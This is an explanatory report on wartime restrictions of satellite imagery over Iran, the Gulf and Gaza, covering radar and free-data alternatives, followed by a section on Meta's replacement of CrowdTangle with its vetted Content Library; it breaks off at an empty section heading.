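Reporters could document a lot despite the two-week delay. In mid-March, the Associated Press' *Satellite images emerge of damage wrought by Iran war* (2026) described destroyed buildings at an American base and ships burning in the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The agency noted that information about damage inside closed military facilities had been especially scarce until then.

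The April rule stopped even these delayed images. Reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that they would otherwise have done stories on weapons, force positions and damage to American equipment. Evan Hill of the Washington Post, whose team counted damage at US bases partly from images published by Iran, said recent Planet images would have made the count more precise and removed any doubt that the Iranian images were real. Investigators of a possible war crime usually need to know what kind of building a strike destroyed and which weapon was used. By November, according to Abdel-Ghani's account of the New York Times video, the restrictions were making both harder to determine.

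Forgeries also became harder to spot. Amir Farhand, founder of the Australian mapping platform Soar, saw a sharp increase in fake satellite images during the war, according to *Humanitarian organizations have expressed concern over Iran's restrictions on satellite imagery*, a translation of the BBC's April report. People can easily expose a fake picture of a burning air base by comparing it with a genuine one from the same day, but fewer can do this when the main daily source closes.

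The restrictions hid Iranian activity as well. Images that the BBC managed to obtain appeared to show Iran repairing tunnel entrances at important missile sites during a ceasefire that had lasted more than a month. Outside experts have used commercial images to follow Iran's nuclear and missile programmes for years, which has often helped governments that want to keep Iran under pressure. An indefinite halt to these images makes that work harder.

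Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, worries that investigators now need expensive commercial images to be believed when they report harm to civilians. If she is right, a blackout also weakens witness accounts and other non-satellite evidence, because editors and officials have come to expect a picture alongside it.

### The danger that Iran would use the images

Planet's stated reason was that Iran might use its images to attack American and allied personnel or civilians. An expert told the BBC that Iran could use American and European images to choose targets, and then use new ones to judge whether its attacks had worked.

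Fresh images help most with targets that move. Iran can find a runway in an old picture, but it might need a new one to see which aircraft are parked there or that soldiers have moved into a makeshift headquarters. Most of this information goes out of date within days. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who accepts that adversaries should not have commercial images for targeting, thinks the March rule was enough. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told Columbia Journalism Review. He was not sure that the indefinite halt solved it.

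A two-week delay is less effective at preventing Iran from assessing the damage from its strikes. A radar that Iran destroys may still be in ruins two weeks later, and Iran would learn from a late picture that it doesn't need to strike again. If crews have repaired the radar, the picture might show that too. This is a fair argument for a longer delay, but not obviously for an indefinite halt. Arana reports that Planet used a 30-day delay during the war in Gaza, where Israeli troops were fighting on the ground, and still maintained extensive coverage of the territory.

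The effect of the restrictions also depends on what Iran could see without American help. In September 2024 Iran acquired TEE-01B, a satellite that had belonged to Jilin-1, China's largest commercial imaging network. Leaked Iranian military documents obtained by the Financial Times show that commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps assigned it to watch American installations, including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* summarises these documents and adds that the network's operator, Chang Guang, has trained an AI model to identify aircraft, warships and military installations in its images. It is unclear whether anyone used the model on images of the bases that Iran attacked in March.

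The United States sanctioned Chang Guang and other firms in May. The State Department accused them of supplying images that had enabled Iranian strikes on American forces, and China's foreign ministry called reports of such links untrue. Several news organisations have also reported that Russia gave Iran targeting data. These accusations support the claim that satellite images can get American soldiers killed, but these images came from foreign satellites, which a request to Planet does not affect.

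As of May, there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Iran could still have bought images through an intermediary, as some space specialists suspected when Reuters reported on the April halt, and an intelligence agency that discovered the purchase might keep it secret. But officials defending an unpopular restriction would have had good reason to publish an example if they had one they could share.

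Iran showed that it could assess damage on its own when it published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites belonging to the United States and its partners. The images appeared genuine when The Washington Post compared them with older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. But in Planet's images the Post also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from Iran's. Iran may have known about these structures and left them out, but if it didn't know, it could have learned about them from American images.

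Critics of the restrictions say that Iran can get the same pictures from China. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, made this point to the New York Times, and Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who specialises in open satellite data, has made it too. They are probably right that the halt cannot stop Iran from getting images, but it may still inconvenience Iran, because a Chinese supplier can refuse a request or take days to fill it, while Planet photographs most places every day. The halt therefore has some military value, but that value is hard to measure from outside and must be weighed against a very large loss to everyone else.

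The restricted area is harder to defend than the delay because it includes places where American forces are not officially stationed. Planet's explanation also mentions allied personnel, who might include Israeli soldiers in Gaza and southern Lebanon, but protecting those soldiers would call for limits around their positions rather than across a whole territory where civilians are living among the ruins.

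### The claim that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment

Several critics believe the government's main aim was to hide bad news. Lair guessed that "embarrassing things that open-source information revealed" had probably driven the halt, and he mentioned pictures of dead schoolgirls and American service members. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar who co-founded the nonprofit satellite initiative Common Space, said he would like to believe the purpose was only to protect troops, but the administration's record had convinced him otherwise. Ballinger makes the accusation most directly in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), which says that Washington is pressing companies to withhold evidence of American strikes on schools and homes.

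The Iranian news agency ABNA24's *Trump administration accused of limiting satellite imagery to conceal wartime damage* makes the same accusation. It adds no evidence, and Iran has an obvious stake in the story.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. In the first week of the war, satellite images contradicted official accounts of the school strike and showed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. Planet imposed its first delay that same week. The indefinite halt followed on 4 April, a day after a plane went down (Michigan Public, 2026). The timing fits a wish to avoid embarrassment, but it also fits the security explanation, because Iran was attacking the bases at the time and commanders have good military reasons to hide the area where a plane has come down.

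The change from a 14-day delay to an indefinite halt is more revealing. By April the delay had already removed most of the targeting risk while still letting the Associated Press show destroyed buildings at an American base. The halt mainly added to this by denying both Iran and the public even delayed pictures of the damage. The strength of the security explanation therefore depends on how badly Iran needed those pictures, and Iran evidently had a fair number of its own.

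The July release is mixed evidence for the accusation. Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that the damage in the reopened images was consistent with what the United States and Israel had said about their campaign. Officials trying only to manage the news would have wanted those images out in March. The images stayed closed for nearly four months, which suggests that the request was broad and cautious, or that nobody had sorted the flattering images from the awkward ones. But Planet reopened sites in Iran first and kept Iraq closed, where images are more likely to show damage to American bases. That order would also make sense if the only concern was the safety of the troops there.

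The companies' reasons for agreeing to the restrictions are clearer than the government's reasons for requesting them. According to Рудич, American defence and intelligence customers provide as much as 59 percent of some operators' revenue. Another satellite expert told the BBC that commercial incentives can lead firms with military contracts into "voluntary compliance". Such a firm can agree to a request without knowing whether the government wants to protect soldiers or avoid bad press, and it has little to gain by asking.

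## What free and foreign images can and cannot replace

After Planet's April cutoff, investigators turned to satellites that the US government does not license. The European Union (EU) gives away optical images from its Copernicus programme's Sentinel-2 satellites and radar images from its Sentinel-1 satellites. Airbus sells much sharper pictures. According to Columbia Journalism Review, researchers also went to Up42 in Berlin, Soar in Australia and SI Imaging Services in South Korea, whose websites resell images from European, South American and Asian satellites. Iran published its own pictures of the American bases it had hit.

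| Source | Finest detail | New images | Price | Who can hold images back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (optical) | 10 m | Every 2 to 5 days, if the sky is clear | Free | EU governments acting together |
| Sentinel-1 (radar) | Coarser than Sentinel-2 | About every 6 days, at night and through cloud too | Free | EU governments acting together |
| Airbus | 30 cm | Irregular, often to order | Low hundreds of dollars an image | Airbus, and governments through sanctions and export controls |
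| Resellers | Varies by satellite | Varies by satellite | Varies | The reseller, the satellite's operator and the operator's government |
| Iranian releases | High resolution | When Iran chooses | Free | Iran |

Sentinel-2 passes over the same spot every five days at the equator and about every two days in Europe, according to futurezone's *Sentinel-2C startet*. Joseph Clark of The Economist, in a newsletter summarised by Internazionale, counts frequent coverage among the advantages of Copernicus. Its coverage is more frequent than that of satellites that take pictures to order, but less frequent than that of Planet, whose satellites came back almost every day.

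Foreign companies can also refuse to share images. Tani (2023) reported in *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* that Planet and Maxar restricted pictures of Gaza in the autumn of 2023, and that Airbus had not shared any. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nutzung von Satellitenbildern* (2026) names Germany among the states that limit access. Chinese suppliers are the least likely to comply with US government requests, but since the US sanctions of May 2026, a US newsroom would need legal advice before paying one.

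European firms have a commercial reason to keep selling images. By May they were gaining customers among energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organisations that wanted to watch the Strait of Hormuz, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. This probably helps newsrooms, since a supplier that stops selling images also loses the oil traders, but it helps less with places traders have no interest in, such as a bombed village.

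### What an analyst can see at each resolution

A building 20 metres by 30, about the size of a small school, covers 600 square metres. Each pixel in a Sentinel-2 image covers 100 square metres, so the building fills about six pixels. At a resolution of three metres, roughly that of Planet's daily images, it fills 67 pixels, and at half a metre it fills 2,400.

Six pixels is the best case, when the walls line up with the pixel grid. If the building sits slightly off the grid, it touches twelve pixels, and only two of them contain nothing but roof. The other ten mix roof with road, yard or trees. An analyst comparing two dates can see that a pale patch has turned dark, which suggests a fire or a collapse between them. Sentinel-2 also records thirteen bands of light, some invisible to the eye, but only four have ten-metre resolution, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). Even with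 these bands, the analyst can't count the impacts or tell whether one wing is still standing.

A resolution of ten metres per pixel is enough for large subjects. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show the scale of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. Bloomberg used them to find tankers that were probably loading at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil hub. A tanker 330 metres long spans 33 pixels in these images. In May, Reuters identified a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near the island.

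At three-metre resolution, the example building measures about seven pixels by ten, enough for an analyst to make out its shape and see which end has collapsed. A car is still only a pixel or two, but a new crater ten metres wide stands out. With daily images, an analyst can usually tell which day a strike happened and may notice damage that nobody has reported.

At half-metre resolution, a two-metre hole in a roof is four pixels wide, so an analyst can distinguish several impacts from one large explosion. This mattered at Minab, where a military base adjoined the school. GIJN reports that, according to Merlyn Thomas of BBC Verify, Planet's high-resolution images allowed her team to analyse multiple strikes on both.

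Clark cites the massacre in El Fasher and the crowds at aid points in Gaza as examples of events that only sharp commercial images can document. A standing person covers about one pixel at half-metre resolution, but at ten-metre resolution a hundred people standing close together could fit inside one pixel.

### Mapping damage with radar

Radar can partly make up for coarse pixels because analysts can compare many readings of the same spot over time. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduced a free map of probable damage in Iran and the Gulf, built on Sentinel-1 data and an algorithm by Ollie Ballinger of University College London.

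The satellite sends microwave pulses at the ground and records the strength of the echoes, called backscatter. A standing building usually gives a strong echo because its walls and the ground form corners that bounce the pulse straight back, while rubble scatters it in many directions. For each pixel, the algorithm takes a year of prewar readings and calculates the range that contains 99 percent of them. It then checks whether the readings since the war began consistently fall outside that range. The readings for one warehouse in south-western Tehran did so from 14 March onwards.

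A single odd reading means very little. On any ordinary day, one percent of pixels fall outside their own 99 percent range, so a map of a million pixels would contain 10,000 false alarms. The algorithm therefore applies a t-test, a standard statistical test that divides the change in a pixel's average by the uncertainty in that change:

t = (average after − average before) ÷ (s × √(1/n after + 1/n before))

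Here s is the normal variation in the pixel's readings and n is the number of images. Suppose s is 1 decibel, the echo has dropped by 3 decibels, and there are 60 images from before the war. With one image from after the strike, the size of t is about 3. With five, it is about 6.4, which is much harder to explain as chance. But at one pass every six days, it takes nearly a month to collect five images.

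The algorithm scored an AUC of 0.87 in tests on more than two million buildings in 30 cities in Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan, Syria and Iraq, using damage labels from the United Nations. This means it ranks a randomly chosen damaged building above a randomly chosen undamaged one about 87 percent of the time. Although it uses free data, it rivals methods that use sharper images and machine learning. Because it compares each pixel only with that pixel's own past values, it also avoids the common problem of models that work in one city but fail in another.

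The score is less reassuring where damage is rare. Conflict Ecology, a laboratory at Oregon State University that also works with Sentinel-1, monitored 2,489,231 buildings in Lebanon and found 2,154 damaged between 28 February and 4 April, or fewer than one in a thousand, according to Dezeen's *Conflict Ecology uses synthetic aperture radar to analyse building damage in Lebanon*. A method that wrongly flagged one percent of the intact buildings would produce nearly 25,000 false alarms. An analyst can remove most of them by setting a stricter threshold, but will then miss more of the lighter damage.

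Radar misses some damage. Bellingcat warns that its map does not readily show drone damage to the sides of high-rise buildings. But radar can detect a collapsed structure whose roof is intact, which an optical image might miss, according to UN-SPIDER's *The oil slick creeping toward Iran's Hara wetlands*.

Bellingcat treats a flagged area as a place to investigate. At Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use, the map indicated damage at a warehouse. A Sentinel-2 image then showed a large black area on the warehouse's white roof, and Qatar's defence ministry had said that at least one Iranian missile hit the base in early March. Together, these three pieces of evidence make a good case that a strike damaged the warehouse, although none would be conclusive alone.

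The greatest strength of radar mapping is that it covers large areas. For The Washington Post, Conflict Ecology compared Sentinel-1 data from before the war with data from 2 to 10 March and found damage in widely separated parts of Iran. No newsroom could have afforded sharp pictures of the whole country, so radar restores some of the ability to discover strikes that monitors lost when they lost access to Planet's images. Radar is less good at convincing sceptics quickly. When the laboratory mapped Gaza early in the war there, "we got a lot of pushback", its co-leader Jamon Van Den Hoek told Supercluster.

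### How the Washington Post checked Iran's pictures

Iran's releases gave reporters the sharp images they could no longer buy, but the Iranian government had good reason to exaggerate its success. Such images have also become easy to fake. Internazionale reports that Henk van Ess, an open-source expert, used an image generator in Google Earth to create a picture of a Gaza hospital with a bomb crater beside it. The tool never refused his requests, and Google later withdrew it.

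*Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains how the reporters checked Iranian images. They first confirmed that 128 images showed the places named in their captions. They then compared these with Sentinel-2 images and with the sharp Planet images they could still get, nearly all taken before Planet's cutoff date of 8 March. The Sentinel-2 images could not confirm every broken roof, but they could show whether something had changed at the right spot. The comparison supported 109 of the Iranian images and was inconclusive for the other 19, which the reporters left out. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the images.

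When the reporters had no high-resolution image of their own, they counted only one damaged structure, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. They also excluded oil refineries and allied bases that US forces do not run. In images dated up to 14 April, they still found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. The total includes the ten structures missing from Iran's pictures. Sam Lair and another outside specialist, William Goodhind, reviewed the work.

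These rules make the count a conservative minimum, and the Post calls it partial. The BBC later found damage at 20 US facilities, according to Ara's *The military cost of the Iran war for the United States*.

The pictures are weaker evidence of how accurately Iran fired. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed them for the Post, said there were "no random craters indicating misses", but Iran chose which pictures to publish and was unlikely to include any that showed misses. Sentinel-2 is unlikely to settle the matter, because a crater a few metres wide is smaller than one pixel. A US military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive and called such assessments potentially misleading, but declined to give specifics.

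### The EU's delays

The Post's check depended heavily on Copernicus, the one source that many investigators assumed would stay open. In May, Antoine Rostand of the French company Kayrros said Copernicus had kept working without any restriction, according to Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* (2026). The EU had been delaying some Copernicus images since the previous year but had not publicly announced it.

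Researchers first noticed gaps in Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea in spring 2025, during an American air campaign against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that was attacking ships from Yemen. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found that the images reappeared after 24 to 48 hours. Several of the gaps coincided with escorts by the EU's naval mission. This suggests an attempt to hide ships, but Hunterbrook did not report how often images vanished when there was no escort. The European Commission, which runs Copernicus, replied that the images were "still accessible", which was true but did not explain the delay.

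On 26 May 2026, the United States formally asked the EU to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data on part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. A committee of national representatives supported the measure on 10 June, and foreign ministers adopted it on 13 July. The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), the Spanish text of the decision, sets no end date and justifies the measure as necessary to stop other states or armed groups from using the images to threaten the interests of the EU or its allies.

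The five coordinates in the EU decision's annex enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of sea east of Oman, on the shipping routes to and from the Strait of Hormuz, so monitors there would mostly be looking for ships, not damaged buildings. The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf* instead described the zone as the Gulf region where strikes were occurring.

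On 29 July, two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared the publication null and void in a one-sentence correction, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The correction does not mention the delay, which continued. A spokesperson later said that the EU does not make such measures public unless the Council decides otherwise, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*. The EU may therefore have published the decision by mistake, but the Commission did not answer Agence France-Presse's questions about the withdrawal. Рудич notes that the Commission also did not tell the news site Euractiv whether this was the first such delay.

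Bellingcat's *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) compared when each satellite image was taken with when it became available to the public. It found delays in four regions. In the Red Sea and around the Gulf of Aden, the delays dated from 2025 and affected only Sentinel-2, so anyone looking for ships could still use radar images. The Gulf of Oman delay began on 15 July 2026. The fourth delay, which nobody had announced, began on 28 March 2026 and affected both Sentinel-2 and radar images of the eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank.

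Hebron, in the West Bank, lies partly inside the delayed area. Sentinel-2 photographed the city on 26 October, shortly after Israeli forces had demolished homes there, but the image of the western half did not appear until the 27th. The delay stopped at a line through the city, which cloud or a satellite fault would not explain.

An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that the delay was meant to "mitigate possible threats" from the war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours, and had nothing to do with events in Gaza. The spokesperson said that all member states had to agree to such decisions, which last as long as necessary, but would not comment on whether American ships in the eastern Mediterranean were the reason for the delay. Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reported that on 5 November the EU confirmed to Agence France-Presse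 that it was applying "restrictive measures" to protect European interests, but did not confirm where.

The security argument for the delay is fairly strong at sea. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers more than 600 kilometres in a day, so a day-old picture is almost useless for aiming at it. That reasoning does not apply to houses in Hebron, which stay in place. The delay may cover land only because Copernicus divides its images into square tiles about 110 kilometres wide, and one tile can include both the coast and part of Hebron. If so, the EU is delaying much more than it needs to. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026) reports that, under EU rules, restrictions should interrupt access as little as possible. It also found no public evidence that anyone had used Sentinel data to threaten European or allied forces.

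A day's delay is much milder than Planet's indefinite halt. It barely affects radar damage maps, which need weeks of images, but it slows reporting on new events. Sentinel-1 images usually appeared within three hours in 2023. If a satellite passes every five days and its images appear promptly, reporters have about a three in five chance of getting a new image within 72 hours of a strike. A 24-hour delay reduces that to two in five, even under clear skies.

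The secrecy is harder to justify than the delay. The EU could publish the delay's area and start date without revealing where any ship was, and researchers would then know that a missing image was only late. Without Bellingcat's comparison, people using the Gaza images would have had no official way to find this out.

### Plans for a nonprofit satellite

The Trump administration has cut funding for the next satellite in Landsat, NASA's long-running programme of free satellite images, and told the agency to study handing the mission to commercial providers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers fear a commercially run Landsat would face the same pressures as Planet.

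Common Space, Bill Greer's nonprofit, wants to build a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists. Greer told the magazine that the organisation was looking for a way to avoid "financial entanglement with the US government or any government". Without such ties, it would not face the pressure that a large defence customer can put on an operator. Common Space would still need a licence from some government, and it is looking for a jurisdiction outside American control. Moving to Europe might not be enough, since EU governments agreed to Washington's request to delay images even from their own satellites.

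Common Space also has to stop armed groups from using its images to find targets. That would probably mean vetting its users, holding back some recent images, or both, and journalists might then make the same complaints about it as they do about Planet. But it would have no military customers to please when making those decisions.

It has not yet raised the money to build and launch a satellite. One satellite could take sharp pictures of sites that investigators already know about but could not match the daily coverage of Planet's fleet.

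## How Meta replaced CrowdTangle with a vetted library

Investigators who lost Planet's pictures could turn to other satellites, but only Meta holds the full record of what people post on Facebook. For nearly eight years, Meta let newsrooms search a large part of that record through CrowdTangle, which it closed in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is much bigger, but only researchers whom Meta and an outside reviewer have approved can use it.

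### What CrowdTangle collected

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in the early 2010s to help activists organise on Facebook. The first version was unsuccessful, but publishers liked a feature that showed which posts on a Facebook page were doing unusually well. Facebook bought the company in November 2016 and made the tool free. By CrowdTangle's account, Facebook then expanded access from 300 media partners to more than 10,000, and began admitting academics and fact-checkers in 2019.

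The database held public posts from more than seven million Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles, two million Instagram accounts and about 20,000 of the busiest sections of Reddit. CrowdTangle added a Facebook page automatically once it had enough followers. The threshold was 100,000 until March 2021, and CrowdTangle's help pages give different figures for the later threshold, 50,000 and 25,000. Users could add smaller public pages themselves.

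For each post, users could see who had published it, when, and how many likes, comments and shares it had at any point since. They could not read the comments, and they could see how many people had viewed a post only if it was a video. The database left out paid advertisements, private groups, posts that Facebook had removed and nearly all personal profiles. CrowdTangle's help page said the tool was not meant to follow "Dan down the street who just took a picture of a fire".

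CrowdTangle's full search tool required an account, and its closing notice (2024) mentions researchers whose applications were still pending. Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (2024) reported that users did not have to apply, but that was true only of a browser extension, which listed the public accounts that had shared a link, and of Live Displays, which were running streams of posts on a topic such as Covid-19. Even so, Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) that tens of thousands of people had access.

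An election monitor could use CrowdTangle to list the candidates' pages and save a search for a false claim about polling stations. CrowdTangle would send an email or Slack message when a post from a listed page started to go viral. The monitor could also download up to 300,000 search results as a spreadsheet and work out which pages had posted the claim first. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino automated much of this. His project looked for groups of accounts that shared the same links in a coordinated way. Three times a day, it sent the results to a shared spreadsheet for fact-checkers.

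Brandy Zadrozny of NBC News said she used CrowdTangle almost every day for stories on militias, health misinformation and fake accounts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook transparency report turns out to be anything but*. Facebook promoted this kind of use, and during the 2020 election it gave access to election boards in every US state.

### The dispute over the top ten

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, set up an automated Twitter account with Giglietto's help. Each day it listed the ten link posts by US pages with the most likes, comments and shares combined. Right-wing commentators did very well. On the list for 13 July 2021, which Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced, Ben Shapiro held four places, though Robert Reich, a former Democratic labour secretary, came tenth.

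Facebook executives objected that engagement was the wrong measure and that Roose should have used reach, the number of people who see a post. Suppose a million people scroll past a weather report and 500 of them comment, while 50,000 people see an angry political video and 5,000 share it. The video gets ten times the engagement with a twentieth of the reach. Facebook had a good point, but it did not regularly publish reach figures, so outsiders could not check its claim that most people saw more centrist news. When Nieman Lab examined the feeds of 173 people in 2020, mainstream publishers ranked highest, but partisan ones were also on the list.

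Some executives proposed adding reach data to CrowdTangle. Silverman replied by email that his team had tried this and that false and misleading stories also rose to the top of lists ranked by reach. "Reach leaderboard isn't a total win from a comms point of view," he wrote.

By then the company was arguing about whether to let outsiders search its data at all. Silverman and Brian Boland, a vice president, wanted to publish as much as possible. Alex Schultz, the chief marketing officer, and others worried that Facebook was giving away too much, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Facebook's Data Wars*. They preferred to release reports the company had prepared itself. In April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees on a video call that Facebook was breaking up their team, The New York Times' *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* reported that July.

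Roose wrote that article, and his own list was a main cause of the dispute, so he was hardly neutral. But Boland confirmed the main point on the record after leaving the company, saying that executives had liked CrowdTangle's transparency until it led to news stories they did not like.

### How Meta wound the tool down

In January 2022 Meta stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users, citing "staffing constraints", according to Euronews' *Meta pauses new users from joining analytics tool CrowdTangle* (2022). Meta had caused these constraints by dispersing CrowdTangle's staff. The tool's release notes list no product changes after October 2021, only the loss of Twitter data in 2023 and the closure. Jordan Wildon of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, complained in AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* that he would have stopped using the tool if there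 had been an alternative.

On 14 March 2024 Meta announced that CrowdTangle would close on 14 August, twelve weeks before the US presidential election. More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, signed an open letter asking Meta to keep the tool running until January 2025. Meta refused, and the closure ended access to CrowdTangle's historical data.

Meta gave two main reasons for replacing CrowdTangle. It wanted to concentrate its resources on the new library, which it had designed partly to meet European rules on sharing data with researchers. A spokesperson also told Nieman Lab that using CrowdTangle to study misinformation "may have caused confusion", because the tool did not measure how many people saw a post. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said it showed only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice".

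Meta's conduct since 2021 makes it hard to believe that technical limits were its only reason for replacing CrowdTangle. It had known for years that the tool lacked reach figures and had considered adding them, but let the tool deteriorate instead. Still, Clegg was right that researchers would learn much more from the new library's data, provided Meta gave them access.

### Applying to the library

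Meta opened the library to applications in November 2023, after a trial with a small group of researchers. The library has a website where researchers can search for and read posts, and an API for those who can program in Python or R. The API works only inside a clean room, a closed computing environment where researchers may analyse data but not freely take it out.

According to Meta's April 2026 overview, applicants must belong to an academic institution or another not-for-profit body that has scientific or public interest research as "a primary purpose or core activity". This excludes commercial newsrooms. Applicants can choose journalism as a field of expertise on the form, but journalists still need a qualifying employer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) complained that even a nonprofit newsroom did not know in August 2024 whether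 it would qualify.

The lead researcher applies in English through Meta's portal, using a work email address and a link to a staff page, and describes the project and the data it needs. The Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French organisation, reviews the application, which typically takes two to three weeks. Meta then processes it, which can take another two to three weeks. CASD may return an incomplete application up to twice before rejecting it. CASD reviews collaborators only after approving the lead researcher, so the rest of a team may start weeks later. Access lasts two years, and according to Meta's application guide, researchers will be able to extend it for two more.

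These rules are in some ways lighter than the original ones. Until December 2025, the University of Michigan's Social Media Archive (SOMAR) handled applications. In 2024, applicants for the API needed approval from an ethics board, signatures from their institution and proof of technical skill. Meta's current guide lists none of these. But Meta now runs the portal and has its own stage after CASD's review, and the guide does not list the grounds on which Meta might reject an applicant CASD has approved.

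Researchers who want the API choose between two clean rooms. Meta's own is free. Since 1 March 2026, SOMAR has charged a $1,000 set-up fee for new users and $371 for each month of use, so a new user pays $5,452 for a full year. A researcher who prefers not to do the analysis on the computers of the company under study has to pay these fees, complete a second application and pass a short security quiz.

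### What researchers can take out

Inside Meta's clean room, researchers write code in a notebook that runs on a remote computer. They can retrieve up to 100,000 results with one query, but Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting* sets a combined limit of 500,000 records in any seven days across the API and the website. At that rate, a team needs 20 weeks to collect ten million posts. Researchers can ask Meta for a higher limit.

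Researchers may take out tables, charts, statistics and code, but not the posts behind them. The website does allow downloads of some posts, from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes and from profiles and Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. If a small-town mayor's page has 8,000 followers, a researcher can read every post but can't download them. A CrowdTangle user could have added the page by hand and exported all its posts.

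Meta does not ask to see a manuscript before publication, but its terms for its research tools allow personal data in exported results only if Meta expressly permits it and the data relates directly to the approved purpose. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism described the 2024 rule as an outright ban and said it meant reporters could not name a person they had found inciting violence. The present wording is milder, but a journalist at an approved nonprofit would still need Meta's permission to name that person.

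Anatoliy Gruzd and Philip Mai tested the clean room in late 2023. In Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024), they reported that they could not load some of the standard software for analysing language or use their usual program for drawing networks. Meta deleted their working files after 30 days. Repeating an analysis could give a different result if users had deleted posts in the meantime. They also found no way to show the underlying data to a journal's reviewers. Meta was still developing the library at the time and may have since fixed some of these problems.

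### The two tools compared

Meta has greatly widened the library since the trial. In January 2024 the library included personal Instagram accounts only if they were verified or had at least 50,000 followers. According to Meta's changelog, it lowered this threshold to 25,000 in April 2024, to 1,000 that November and to 100 in November 2025. The last two cuts also applied to Facebook profiles. Researchers gained access to comments in 2024, Marketplace listings and fundraisers in 2025 and Facebook channels in March 2026. But in November 2024 Meta excluded public data from China, North Korea, South Korea and Togo, and it still leaves out a few countries that it does not name in its overview.

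| Feature | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Newsrooms, researchers, fact-checkers and others with an account; a few features open to anyone | Approved members of academic and not-for-profit research bodies |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, Reddit; some Twitter data until 2023 | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp channels |
| Personal profiles and accounts | Verified Facebook profiles; Instagram accounts with over 50,000 followers | Verified, or at least 100 followers |
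| Comments | Number only | Full text, with search |
| Views | Videos only | Posts in general |
| Following a topic | Saved searches, email and Slack alerts | Dashboards that refresh automatically |
| Downloads | Up to 300,000 search results | Posts from larger Facebook and Instagram accounts |
| Price | Free | Free, except in SOMAR's clean room |

In mid-2024 the nonprofit newsroom Proof News, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute compared CrowdTangle with the library on eleven topics and concluded that the library had fewer features. They listed its advantages as view counts, comments and short videos, and its drawbacks as limits on exports, no direct links to posts, weaker collaboration tools and no way to follow a post's performance over time. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin, one of the researchers they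 interviewed, said some applications had been stuck for a month or longer.

The investigators published little about how they chose the eleven topics or how much weight each deserved. They compared features but did not run the same search in both tools and count the posts returned. Their result is good evidence that the library was harder to work with in 2024, but it does not show that researchers would find less in it. Some of the detail is also out of date, because Meta has since added shared dashboards and researchers can now edit lists of accounts together.

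Naomi Shiffman worked with both CrowdTangle and the library at the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on Meta's decisions about posts. She said in Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* (2024) that, as of March 2024, CrowdTangle covered Instagram better and could search for phrases, while the library could search only for single words. CrowdTangle also recorded engagement every 15 minutes, which showed how fast a post was spreading. The board had used it as a last resort when Meta would not provide data. Meta has lowered the follower threshold for Instagram accounts in the library twice since April 2024, so the complaint about coverage is probably obsolete.

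*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports a May 2024 survey in which 32 of 36 respondents thought the closure would hinder their work. Eleven had applied to the library, and four had gained access. The sample is tiny, and people upset about the closure were presumably more likely to answer. CrowdTangle was also still running, so respondents could only predict the effects of losing it.

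*Threads*, a later assessment by the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, rated the library's API below its minimum standard because researchers cannot extract structured data to their own computers. Any clean room would fail that requirement, regardless of how much data it holds.

### Why more data can mean less monitoring

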